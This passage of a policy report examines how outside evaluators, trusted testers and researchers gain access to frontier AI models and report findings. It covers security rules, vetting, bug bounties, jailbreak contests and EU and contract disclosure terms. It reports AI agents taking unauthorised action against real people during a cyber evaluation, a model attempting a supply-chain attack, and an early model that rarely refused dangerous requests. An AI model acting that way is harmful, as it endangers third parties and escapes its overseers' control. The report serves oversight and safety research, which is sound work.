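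Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can let evaluators run their tests through a controlled interface, so the model never leaves its servers. It can also give them temporary accounts, log everything they do, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but consider this impractical for now. These measures probably protect better against theft of the model than against leaks of what evaluators learn, since they can still remember a jailbreak after their accounts are deleted.

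The model can also be a security risk during a test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to compromise software or a supplier that other organisations rely on. By October AISI had changed the security of its evaluations and said some work remained. Developers have good reason to ask how a small non-profit would contain the same model if a specialist government institute can lose control of a test.

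OpenAI has also tightened its own rules in response to Astra's cyber abilities. It said it was introducing isolated testing environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Outside evaluators will probably face rules at least as strict as those for OpenAI's staff. Meeting them will take money and time, and some organisations with the right expertise may lack the resources.

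Developers also have to spend staff time setting up access, answering questions and supervising the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle it all and shortening negotiations by using standard terms, such as those in the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations. They argue that companies already pay for other voluntary assessments, so the benefits may well justify the effort. Neither they nor the developers have published figures that would show whether they do.

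Release dates are perhaps the hardest constraint on outside testing, because a long test can delay a launch and developers keep changing their models until shortly before release. Evaluators who start early may spend weeks on a version that differs from the one the public gets, but waiting for the final version leaves no time to fix the problems they find.

The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment suggests that testers could reduce this problem by starting with an early version and then checking the updated ones. OpenAI would have had to provide access on 19 October instead of 26 October to give SecureBio 20 working days before the same final report. If a usable version existed by then, the extra week need not have delayed the release.

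Deeper access would need more preparation than that. An evaluator who receives the model's internals for only a week may not have time to use them, so a developer that gives deep access so briefly gains little in return for the security risk. Charnock and colleagues believe the companies could already provide Level 2 access, and parts of it exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of how their safeguards work, along with their classifiers' scores. A developer could extend this access to other evaluators one at a time, starting with those that can show that they are able to contain the model.

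## What do developers learn from trusted testers?

Trusted testers are vetted users who get early or less restricted access to a model. They use it for their own work, often for months, so they may notice things that no test was designed to find. Outside evaluators usually have a model for a few weeks and spend that time testing it.

Developers run trusted-tester programmes for two purposes. One is to give an ability to people who can do good with it, for instance by letting the maintainers of important software search their code for flaws before criminals do. The other is to find out what the ability is and what harm it could do. A single programme can serve both purposes, but they call for different designs. To spread the benefits, a developer would choose the organisations that can do the most good and ask little of them in return. To learn about the model, it would choose people who use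 it in many different ways, ask them to record surprises, and have someone on its staff read the reports. The best-documented programmes of 2026 are mostly designed to spread the benefits.

A developer may also limit early access for reasons of its own or at a government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI told the government who was taking part and planned a general release within weeks.

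### From application to revocation

GPT-Rosalind, a life science research model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, has one of the more fully described vetting systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI relies mainly on controlling who can use it.

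An organisation applies through OpenAI's *Request access* form, and the person who submits it must then pass a government ID check. OpenAI looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation also needs a named person accountable for safety, a process for reporting misconduct, and controls against insider misuse of the model. OpenAI runs further business and compliance checks on applicants outside government, partly to catch fraudulent ones.

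Approved customers may give access only to staff who need it and must withdraw it when the need ends. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread.

OpenAI then monitors how customers use the model. It draws on automated classifiers, warning signs from accounts or whole organisations, information from the customer and, in some cases, review by specialists. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions, or narrow or revoke the customer's access. OpenAI blocks unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models, but not for these customers, so a customer could receive a dangerous answer before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it.

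Access requirements can be even stricter. *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a listing in the TrustList software directory, reports that customers for OpenAI's restricted hacking model need both the company's highest level of cybersecurity access and separate approval for the model.

Vetted access can also outlast the trial period. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), GPT-Rosalind left its research preview on 11 September and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. Many of its testers are therefore now paying customers who may not think of themselves as testers.

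### How an observation reaches the risk team

Monitoring can show a developer that a customer is breaking the rules, but is much less likely to show that an honest scientist was surprised by a model's answer. Suppose a virologist asks GPT-Rosalind why an experiment keeps failing and gets an answer that only a handful of specialists could have given. The exchange looks like normal research to a classifier. OpenAI's risk assessors would hear about it only if the virologist realised that the answer mattered beyond the experiment, knew whom to tell, and took the trouble to report it.

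OpenAI has published no such route for Rosalind Biodefense, the programme it launched on 29 May to help outside teams build defences against biological threats. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes who can apply and what they will get, but not how they should report a worrying ability. On the application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks teams how they will make their results available to others, and it favours projects that could identify new ways for AI to support life science research. The applications should teach OpenAI a good deal about where the model is useful. The page mentions no duty to report dangers, although a customer's contract could add one.

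The misconduct processes that OpenAI requires do not fill this gap, because they belong to the customer and cover wrongdoing by staff rather than newly discovered model capabilities.

OpenAI expects its partnerships to inform its safeguards and tests, and lists partners' feedback among the things that can reduce the risk of misuse. It also promises to publish general findings where this would not create information hazards. But the plan doesn't explain how OpenAI will collect the feedback or who will decide whether an observation is serious.

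A reporting route can be as simple as a short form that asks what the user was trying to do, what the model did, how long the task would normally take, and whether a beginner could have used the answer. With those answers, someone on the risk team could try to reproduce the result and, if they succeeded, turn it into a test for the next model.

### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The company had not released the model publicly because it believed no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The partners were to use the model to defend their own systems, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

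In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for deciding who most needs the model's help, but a developer that mainly wanted to learn about the model would probably choose a more varied group.

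Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The model also had uses beyond searching code. At one bank, it helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

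The partners' total of 10,000 should be treated with some caution because Anthropic doesn't say how many of those flaws were confirmed as real or as serious as rated. It does give those figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model. Of the 1,752 apparently serious flaws it had checked, mostly by independent security firms, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

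These results mostly confirmed an ability that Anthropic already knew about. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The vendor WaveSpeedAI's blog recounts one of Anthropic's examples, in which the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the first request. The partners added evidence that the ability held up in everyday work on large, complicated systems that Anthropic did not run.

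Anthropic also learned what happens after someone finds a flaw. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Most of the reports were still recent and the count probably missed some fixes, but several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that people could no longer check and fix flaws as fast as AI could find them, and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. The maintainers were not testers, since they received the model's findings rather than the model, but Anthropic learned something about the risk from their complaints that it could not have learned from a test of hacking skill.

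### Have trusted testers found dangers the developer missed?

Neither of Anthropic's updates names a danger that a Glasswing partner found and the company had missed. OpenAI's documents on Rosalind Biodefense report no such discovery either, but most date from the programme's first weeks, when users had had little time to find anything.

Testers may have found more than the companies have published. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so users have time to update their software. Anthropic therefore published only totals and selected examples in May, and promised more detail once the fixes were in wide use. In biology, describing a surprising ability could be an information hazard, so a company might never do so in public.

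The developers had also tested these models thoroughly before giving users access, so users had less to discover. On an OpenAI test of predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure would affect the outcome, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general model it came from. OpenAI had already rated the model's biological and chemical abilities as "High". Customers could tell the company whether that score matters much for their own experiments, but they were unlikely to be the first to discover the model's ability in biology.

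SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused certain requests. That is the sort of finding that would count, but SecureBio was working as an evaluator and looking for this kind of fault. A water company given a model to search its own code has no reason to check what the model refuses.

### The programmes compared

The Cyber Verification Program in the table is a separate Anthropic scheme for security professionals, who can apply to use the company's models without some of the safeguards against hacking.

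| Programme | Who gets in | What they receive | What they must report | What the developer has published about results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams anywhere in the world that are building biological defences | Free use of GPT-Rosalind and help with launching their tools | Applicants explain how they will share results; the published instructions mention no duty to report dangers | Partners' plans, such as faster vaccine development and screening of enzymes |
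| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 200 organisations whose software many others depend on | Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work | The updates state no duty, though partners have told Anthropic how many flaws they found | More than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and a shortage of people to fix such flaws |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals with legitimate work, such as testing a client's defences | Anthropic's models without certain safeguards | The updates state no duty | No results in the updates |

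Anthropic has also planned vetted access for life scientists. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a very broad biology filter. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company later rewrote the filter's rules with feedback from internal and external experts, so that it blocked fewer harmless requests. In August, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional research or drug development, and that Anthropic intended to close the gap through trusted access for vetted researchers.

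OpenAI gives a similar reason for offering selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

Vetted scientists could be especially useful in showing a developer where its safeguards are too strict. A refusal log records what the filter blocked, but not whether the person asking was honest. A vetted laboratory can show that a blocked request was part of a real vaccine project. The laboratory can tell the developer much less about whether the safeguards are strong enough, particularly if it uses a version of the model with few safeguards.

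### Who is missing from a vetted group

Vetting is meant to exclude people who would misuse the model, so it also excludes most of the behaviour that would show how misuse works. Suppose one user in 100 would discover a certain useful ability, and one in 100,000 would try a certain kind of attack. Among 4,000 testers, about 40 would discover the ability, but the chance that any would try the attack is only 4%, and vetting would lower it further. If the developer then released the model to 10 million people, about 100 would try the attack. Months of trouble-free use by trusted testers are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release to everyone.

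Developers can learn more about misuse by watching how the general public uses their models. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases, which it had found itself, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases suggest that a scientific career is not enough to make someone a safe user, which is one reason to keep monitoring people after they pass the checks.

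The selection problem matters less in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same skills. Both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, and some defensive work, such as penetration testing, consists of simulated attacks. During Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built a working attack on it. The attack would have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Anthropic's team was looking for flaws to fix, but it also learned what an attacker with the same model could have done.

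The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which OpenAI names as a partner, plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes faster, both for medicines and to study emerging threats. If the model turns out to be very good at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, that is worth knowing whatever the user's intentions.

But legitimate use only partly overlaps with misuse. Glasswing partners search their own code, with permission and with colleagues who know how it works, whereas an attacker has to get into an unfamiliar network, avoid being noticed and make use of whatever is there. In biology, OpenAI's rules forbid some of the most dangerous research, and the model should refuse to help with weapons, so legitimate users will reveal little about what it can do in either area. They are also experts, who can spot and correct a mistake that would defeat a novice. Their experience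 is therefore better evidence of what the model can do for a skilled team than of how much it would help a beginner.

A developer could make up for some of this by admitting people whose job is to think like attackers. Anthropic said in June that later expansions of Glasswing would give priority to safety testers, along with more infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software. Safety testers are more likely than a hospital or a power company to attempt what an attacker would, and to recognise results that Anthropic needs to hear about.

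## How do academics and independent researchers get access and report?

University groups and independent researchers choose their own questions, which may include some that a developer would rather not pay anyone to answer. Most start after a model's release and study the same version everyone else uses. They usually work through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send many requests automatically.

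During the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI gave some academics much earlier access by sharing the unreleased full model with four research groups under a non-commercial agreement. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a 10-point scale. A medium-sized version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI had already released the version that scored 6.72, so the results suggested that the full model would make false news only slightly more convincing.

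The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism retrained GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily people could detect text from retrained versions, and the University of Oregon looked for biases. These partners could study and retrain a model before the public had it, and they published their findings. Few academics have since been able to do all of this with a frontier model.

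### Researcher access programmes

Most current programmes subsidise access to models that anyone can already buy. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to spend within a year on any of its publicly available models. It is especially interested in people with little funding or institutional support. However, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to people with an active affiliation to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, so unaffiliated independent researchers cannot apply.

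Anthropic has given selected safety researchers access to its models since 2022, before it sold Claude commercially, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* once asked applicants to email their institution, role, online profiles, relevant work and a research plan of two or three sentences. The company now runs an External Researcher Access Program, which gives free credits for work on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The program does not include unreleased or experimental models.

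A separate Anthropic programme, AI for Science, supports people who want to use Claude in their research rather than study its risks. It is much more generous, with grants originally of up to $20,000 over six months. Anthropic later raised the limit to $50,000 per project, as announced in *Expanding support for scientists*.

| Programme | Who may apply | Support | Subjects | How the company chooses |
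|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher Access Program (OpenAI) | Researchers at universities, research organisations and research non-profits | Up to $1,000 in credits | Alignment, fairness, social effects, misuse, robustness and others | Relevance to OpenAI's priorities and checks for fraud, four times a year |
| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | AI safety and alignment researchers | Free credits | AI safety and alignment | Earlier applicants described their plan and past work |
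| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Mainly biology and other sciences | Scientific merit, likely impact, feasibility and a biosecurity check |
| Gemini Academic Program (Google, as of 2025) | Researchers at academic institutions | Credits and higher limits on use | Includes evaluation and scientific discovery | At Google's discretion |

A $1,000 grant covers thousands of short questions to a model, but long tasks cost more. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network used about $50 of computing, so the grant would pay for about 20 such attempts. The wait can also be long. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive credits about four to six weeks after the review ends, so someone who applies in early July might not start until late October.

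Biologists whom Anthropic supports can use only its Opus models, because its Fable models have a biology filter. They therefore cannot use their credits to test a Fable model's knowledge of their field.

Researchers must also obey the ordinary rules of use. OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming among the subjects it wants people to study, but says its usage policies still apply to those researchers. If it suspends a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher has to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic gives no exemption to participants in AI for Science who want to study jailbreaks, and it acts against any organisation whose requests break its rules too often.

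### What Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024

These difficulties are not new. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection treated outside researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen read the companies' policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They left out Meta because people could download its Llama 2 model and study it without the company's permission.

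Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers. Applicants usually had to disclose their research plans, which helped companies screen out people with bad intentions but also let companies turn down work that threatened their interests. The choice of subjects reflected some of these interests. Inflection, for instance, brought in outside red teamers for biological engineering, which it already considered a high risk. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite an earlier finding that people who knew OpenAI staff seemed to get into its programmes more easily.

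Some researchers couldn't afford access, because a systematic test may involve sending a model many similar requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered subsidised access, as did the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot. OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits to the pilot for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

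Researchers also risked losing their accounts. To test a safeguard, they often have to request what the company's rules forbid, which looks the same to the developer as an attack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund when researchers tested whether its image generator would copy protected works. Suspensions seemed fairly rare, but even a small risk matters to someone whose project depends on one account.

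Changes between model versions made results hard to repeat. Google offered fixed versions of Gemini with published end dates, and Cohere and OpenAI also gave researchers ways to identify or keep a version. But products also include filters and hidden instructions, which developers could change without notice. At one time, both DALL-E and Gemini added words to users' requests so that pictures of people would be more diverse. A researcher who did not know this could easily have attributed that diversity to the model itself.

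### What has changed since

Developers still choose who gets support and on what terms. OpenAI judges whether a proposal fits its own research priorities, and Anthropic gives only a very small number of testing partners access to its unreleased models. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to select researchers instead. Such a body could still screen applicants for security, but it would have less reason to reject a study that might embarrass the developer.

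Subsidies for scientists who use AI have grown, but OpenAI's grants for safety research remain small. Neither OpenAI's programme nor AI for Science has removed the threat of suspension.

Fixed model versions are now common, but the safeguards around them still change. For example, Anthropic rewrote the rules of Claude Fable 5's biology filter after the model's release. A researcher measuring how often the product blocked harmless questions would have got different results before and after the change, even though the model's name stayed the same. Papers on safeguards therefore need to give the date of each test as well as the model version, and even then other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

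Harrington and Vermeulen describe one technical way to give researchers more access without handing them the model. The researcher first writes a test for a mock system with invented data. The developer then runs the researcher's code on the real system and returns the results. This would protect the company's secrets, but the researcher would have to trust the developer to run the code on the right version. The method also suits planned measurements better than open-ended exploration, in which researchers may choose each question based on the last answer.

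### The case for a safe harbour

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and allows companies to sue people who do. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, holding that someone who is entitled to see information does not violate the Act merely by using that access for an improper purpose. A researcher who types forbidden requests into an ordinary account has therefore arguably broken only the company's terms of service. But Harrington and Vermeulen point out that it is unclear how the law applies, and that this uncertainty can deter researchers.

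The Department of Justice has said it will not prosecute security research done in good faith. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers someone who makes a model produce dangerous text without breaking into anything. EU law encourages member states to protect security researchers but does not require them to.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make a legal and a technical commitment to researchers. Under the legal commitment, developers would not sue people who test models in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical commitment, developers would protect researchers' accounts. Researchers would register their identity and plans in advance, so that if monitoring flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the plan. Researchers who lost their accounts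 would get the reasons, a prompt appeal to an independent reviewer, and their access back if they had acted in good faith.

Developers reasonably object to a broad exemption because an attacker could pose as a researcher. Even real credentials don't guarantee safe use. Anthropic identified scientists using Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Registration partly addresses this objection because the company can compare a person's use with the project they registered. Someone who registered a study of election misinformation and then asked hundreds of questions about growing viruses would stand out. Registration would work less well against someone whose project was in virology.

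Companies have adopted the legal promise more readily than the technical one. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published an explicit safe harbour for security research, such as finding a bug that exposes customers' data. Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any of the six developers also protected safety research, such as showing that a model will help with a weapon.

There are now more ways to report safety problems. By July 2026, Anthropic had an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues, a form for security flaws, and reward programmes that covered its classifiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists user feedback and external reporting forms among the ways the company detects safety incidents. But a reporting address does not protect the person who writes to it, and someone who sends Anthropic a jailbreak also tells the company that their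 account broke its rules.

### Flaws that affect several developers

Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows from how software companies handle security flaws. A jailbreak discovered in one company's model often works on other companies' models, but a researcher may have to find the right contact at each company and explain the problem separately, and some companies may never hear about it.

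The paper proposes a standard report stating which systems a flaw affects, how to reproduce it, and who it could harm. It also sets out rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security bugs, and would protect the people who sent them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected and help them agree when to make it public.

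The centre is the most ambitious part. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models and the researcher tells only one. That company can repair its safeguards within days, but if it or the researcher then publishes the details, attackers can use the method against the other four. A centre could warn all five before the details are published. But it would also hold a collection of working attacks on the most capable models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

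Developers already share some of this information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range of outside parties. The forum could develop into something like the proposed centre, but because the companies run it, it would have to persuade researchers that it would pass on reports its members found awkward. Researchers still do most of the work of notifying every developer, since each has its own form or address.

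### Bug bounties

Software companies have long used bug bounties to pay people who find flaws and report them privately. OpenAI started one in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and later raised the maximum to $100,000. It covers faults in OpenAI's software, such as a way to read another customer's conversations, but excludes jailbreaks. Getting a model to produce dangerous output differs from finding a software bug because there may be no single line of code to fix.

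Developers therefore run separate contests to test their safeguards, mostly those against biological and chemical weapons. The goal is usually to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a set of forbidden questions. This is more worrying than a trick that works once, because an attacker planning a weapon would need many answers.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. In a July 2025 contest, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak got ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten biological and chemical questions. The first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks could win $10,000. Participants entered by invitation or application, and OpenAI looked for experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity. They signed an agreement to keep their requests, the model's answers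 and their findings confidential.

Two Anthropic exercises show how much the result can depend on who takes part and what they attack. In the first, 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the company's classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic put a later version online for a week and let anyone try. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

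The results show that a contest without a winner is weak evidence that a safeguard will hold. Someone able to defeat the safeguard may not have entered, or may have stopped trying because the prize was too small. The results don't show that the public is better at this than invited experts, because the two exercises used different questions and Anthropic had adjusted the later version to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to defeat.

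Bounties reveal very little about new dangerous capabilities. The developer writes the forbidden questions, so it already has a good idea of what the model can answer, and the judges check only whether the safeguards let the answers through. An entrant who noticed that the model was unexpectedly good at designing experiments would win nothing for reporting it. A researcher could measure a new ability more easily using a helpful-only model without safeguards, which bounties do not offer.

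A prize for only the first winner also gives entrants little reason to report partial successes. If someone gets answers to seven of ten questions, the developer would probably want to know how, but the entrant may prefer to keep the method secret and try again in the next contest. Smaller payments for partial results could fix this, but the company's staff would have more reports to check.

### Free access under the EU Code

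The EU's Code of Practice goes further than any of the voluntary programmes. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers monitoring after a model goes on sale, which is separate from the outside testing that the Code expects before release. Companies that sign the chapter must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators adequate free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
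- that model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer, if there is one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, along with its chain of thought if available

The company can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or as a download. It must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, but it can set stricter criteria and security rules for the version with few safeguards. An academic who meets the criteria could study a helpful-only model without working for the developer. The credit programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer access to helpful-only models.

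The company may look at evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks. It cannot train its models on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which protects the tests as well as the evaluators.

Measure 3.5 also contains a safe harbour. Companies must not retaliate against these evaluators for their testing or for what they publish, either in court or by technical means such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not:

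- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public
- use their findings to threaten the company or others

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days from the day the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

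Six weeks is shorter than the usual 90 days for software flaws, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install an update. Six weeks is less helpful for a model that people have already downloaded.

The protection is strong for evaluators who receive access under the Measure, but it does not clearly cover a graduate student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account. For people like this, the Code gives only examples of what a company might do, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and support for academic research.

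### The exemption for similarly safe models

A company does not have to give this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same risk. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so if a new model were much better at hacking than its predecessor but no more dangerous in biology, the company might have to give access to cyber evaluators but not to biologists.

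This makes sense for small updates, which would otherwise require a new round of access every few weeks. But the company makes the comparison itself. It must justify its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, but outsiders who might have shown the conclusion was wrong may never see the model.

A company that compared only the models' abilities could have judged the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra about as safe as its predecessor. The two had similar biological abilities, but the early version refused far fewer dangerous requests when its classifiers were off. SecureBio found the difference because it already had access.

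### Published criteria and enforcement

Published criteria for selecting evaluators should be the easiest part of Measure 3.5 for outsiders to check, but they are hard to find. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page, which collects its documents on the law, links to its frameworks and to contact routes for customers, copyright complaints and security reports. It has no such criteria and no way for evaluators to apply. OpenAI may have published the criteria elsewhere, though an academic would probably start on that page.

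Anthropic publishes criteria for its AI for Science programme, but they are for scientists who want to use its standard models, so they do not meet the Measure's requirement. Its credit programme for safety researchers excludes unreleased models, which would rule out a helpful-only version.

The European Commission lists the companies that have signed the Code, but does not show which of them have published criteria. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common application form, so that researchers would not have to work out each company's process.

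In August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission mentions no action over researchers' access on its page about the Code.

Any such action would be indirect, because a company that ignored Measure 3.5 could try to show that it had met its duties under the Act by other means. The AI Office could still easily ask each signatory for a link to its criteria. It would be much harder to decide whether a company had admitted enough evaluators or given them enough access, since the Measure does not define "adequate".

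## What may outsiders say about what they find?

Under the EU Code, evaluators with free access to a released model can normally publish their findings within 30 business days of reporting them to the developer. Outsiders who test OpenAI's models before release work under stricter terms, signing non-disclosure agreements and publishing only what OpenAI has reviewed and approved. Terms like these determine whether a finding reaches other developers, governments and the public, or only the model's developer.

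In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its contracts with these testers. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an individual evaluator may have agreed to different terms.

### OpenAI's contract terms

Under the publication clause, an outside evaluator (the "Supplier") may use the results for research, education and academic publication, as long as the use is not commercial. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement. It must also send OpenAI anything it wants to publish and wait for written approval.

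A university group could therefore write a paper, but a security company probably couldn't sell the same results to another client. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so OpenAI could delay a paper by not replying. It also doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing.

The clause treats unreleased models and everything they produce as confidential, along with any results the evaluator got by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. Results from the finished product are therefore no longer confidential under this clause once OpenAI launches it. But the definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots". The public never gets a helpful-only version and seldom gets an early snapshot, so results from these usually stay confidential after the launch.

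SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra came from an early version of this kind, with its biological classifiers off. Under these terms, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's permission to report the finding even after the finished model was on sale.

A separate, broader confidentiality clause covers anything evaluators learn about OpenAI's business or technology while doing the work, as well as the results of the work and the terms of the contract. Evaluators may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI. The clause does not cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator got from a third party with the right to share it.

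Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak in an unreleased OpenAI model and suspects it would also work on a competitor's. The jailbreak is part of the evaluator's results, so warning the competitor would require OpenAI's approval. The excerpts contain no exception for urgent warnings to other companies or to governments, although the full contracts may.

In the remaining excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, unless the information is a trade secret. The researcher must protect a trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, for as long as it remains one. The excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a "Supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement, and the time limit may not apply to some evaluators.

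If OpenAI told a researcher something on 26 October 2026, the researcher could repeat it from 26 October 2028, provided it was not a trade secret. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in 15 months, so a finding published after those two years would probably concern a model that few people still used.

The same excerpt lets researchers publish results from the generally available version of a model. It also allows disclosures that a law or a court requires, if the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

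| What the evaluator wants to publish | Position under the excerpts |
|---|---|
| A result from an unreleased model, before launch | Needs OpenAI's written approval |
| A result from a helpful-only version, after the finished model's launch | Still needs approval, because the public never got that version |
| A result from the version on sale, after launch | Needs approval under the publication clause; free to publish under the excerpt with the two-year limit |
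| A testing method that the evaluator devised before the project | Free to publish, if it reveals nothing about OpenAI |
| The fact that OpenAI refused to approve a report | Probably needs approval, because the clause covers almost anything learned about OpenAI during the work |

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Confidentiality also benefits evaluators, since the company can show them non-public information that it would not give to someone free to repeat it. A factual check can catch evaluators' mistakes.

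OpenAI lists reports on GPT-5 by METR and Irregular, and a report on o1 by Apollo Research, as examples of work published after review. These show that OpenAI approves detailed reports, but not how often it withholds approval or asks for changes. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that awkward findings can be published. It came out on 2 December 2026, 15 days after the model's release, and described how rarely the early version had refused. OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, which made publication less damaging to the company.

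### Redactions that readers can see

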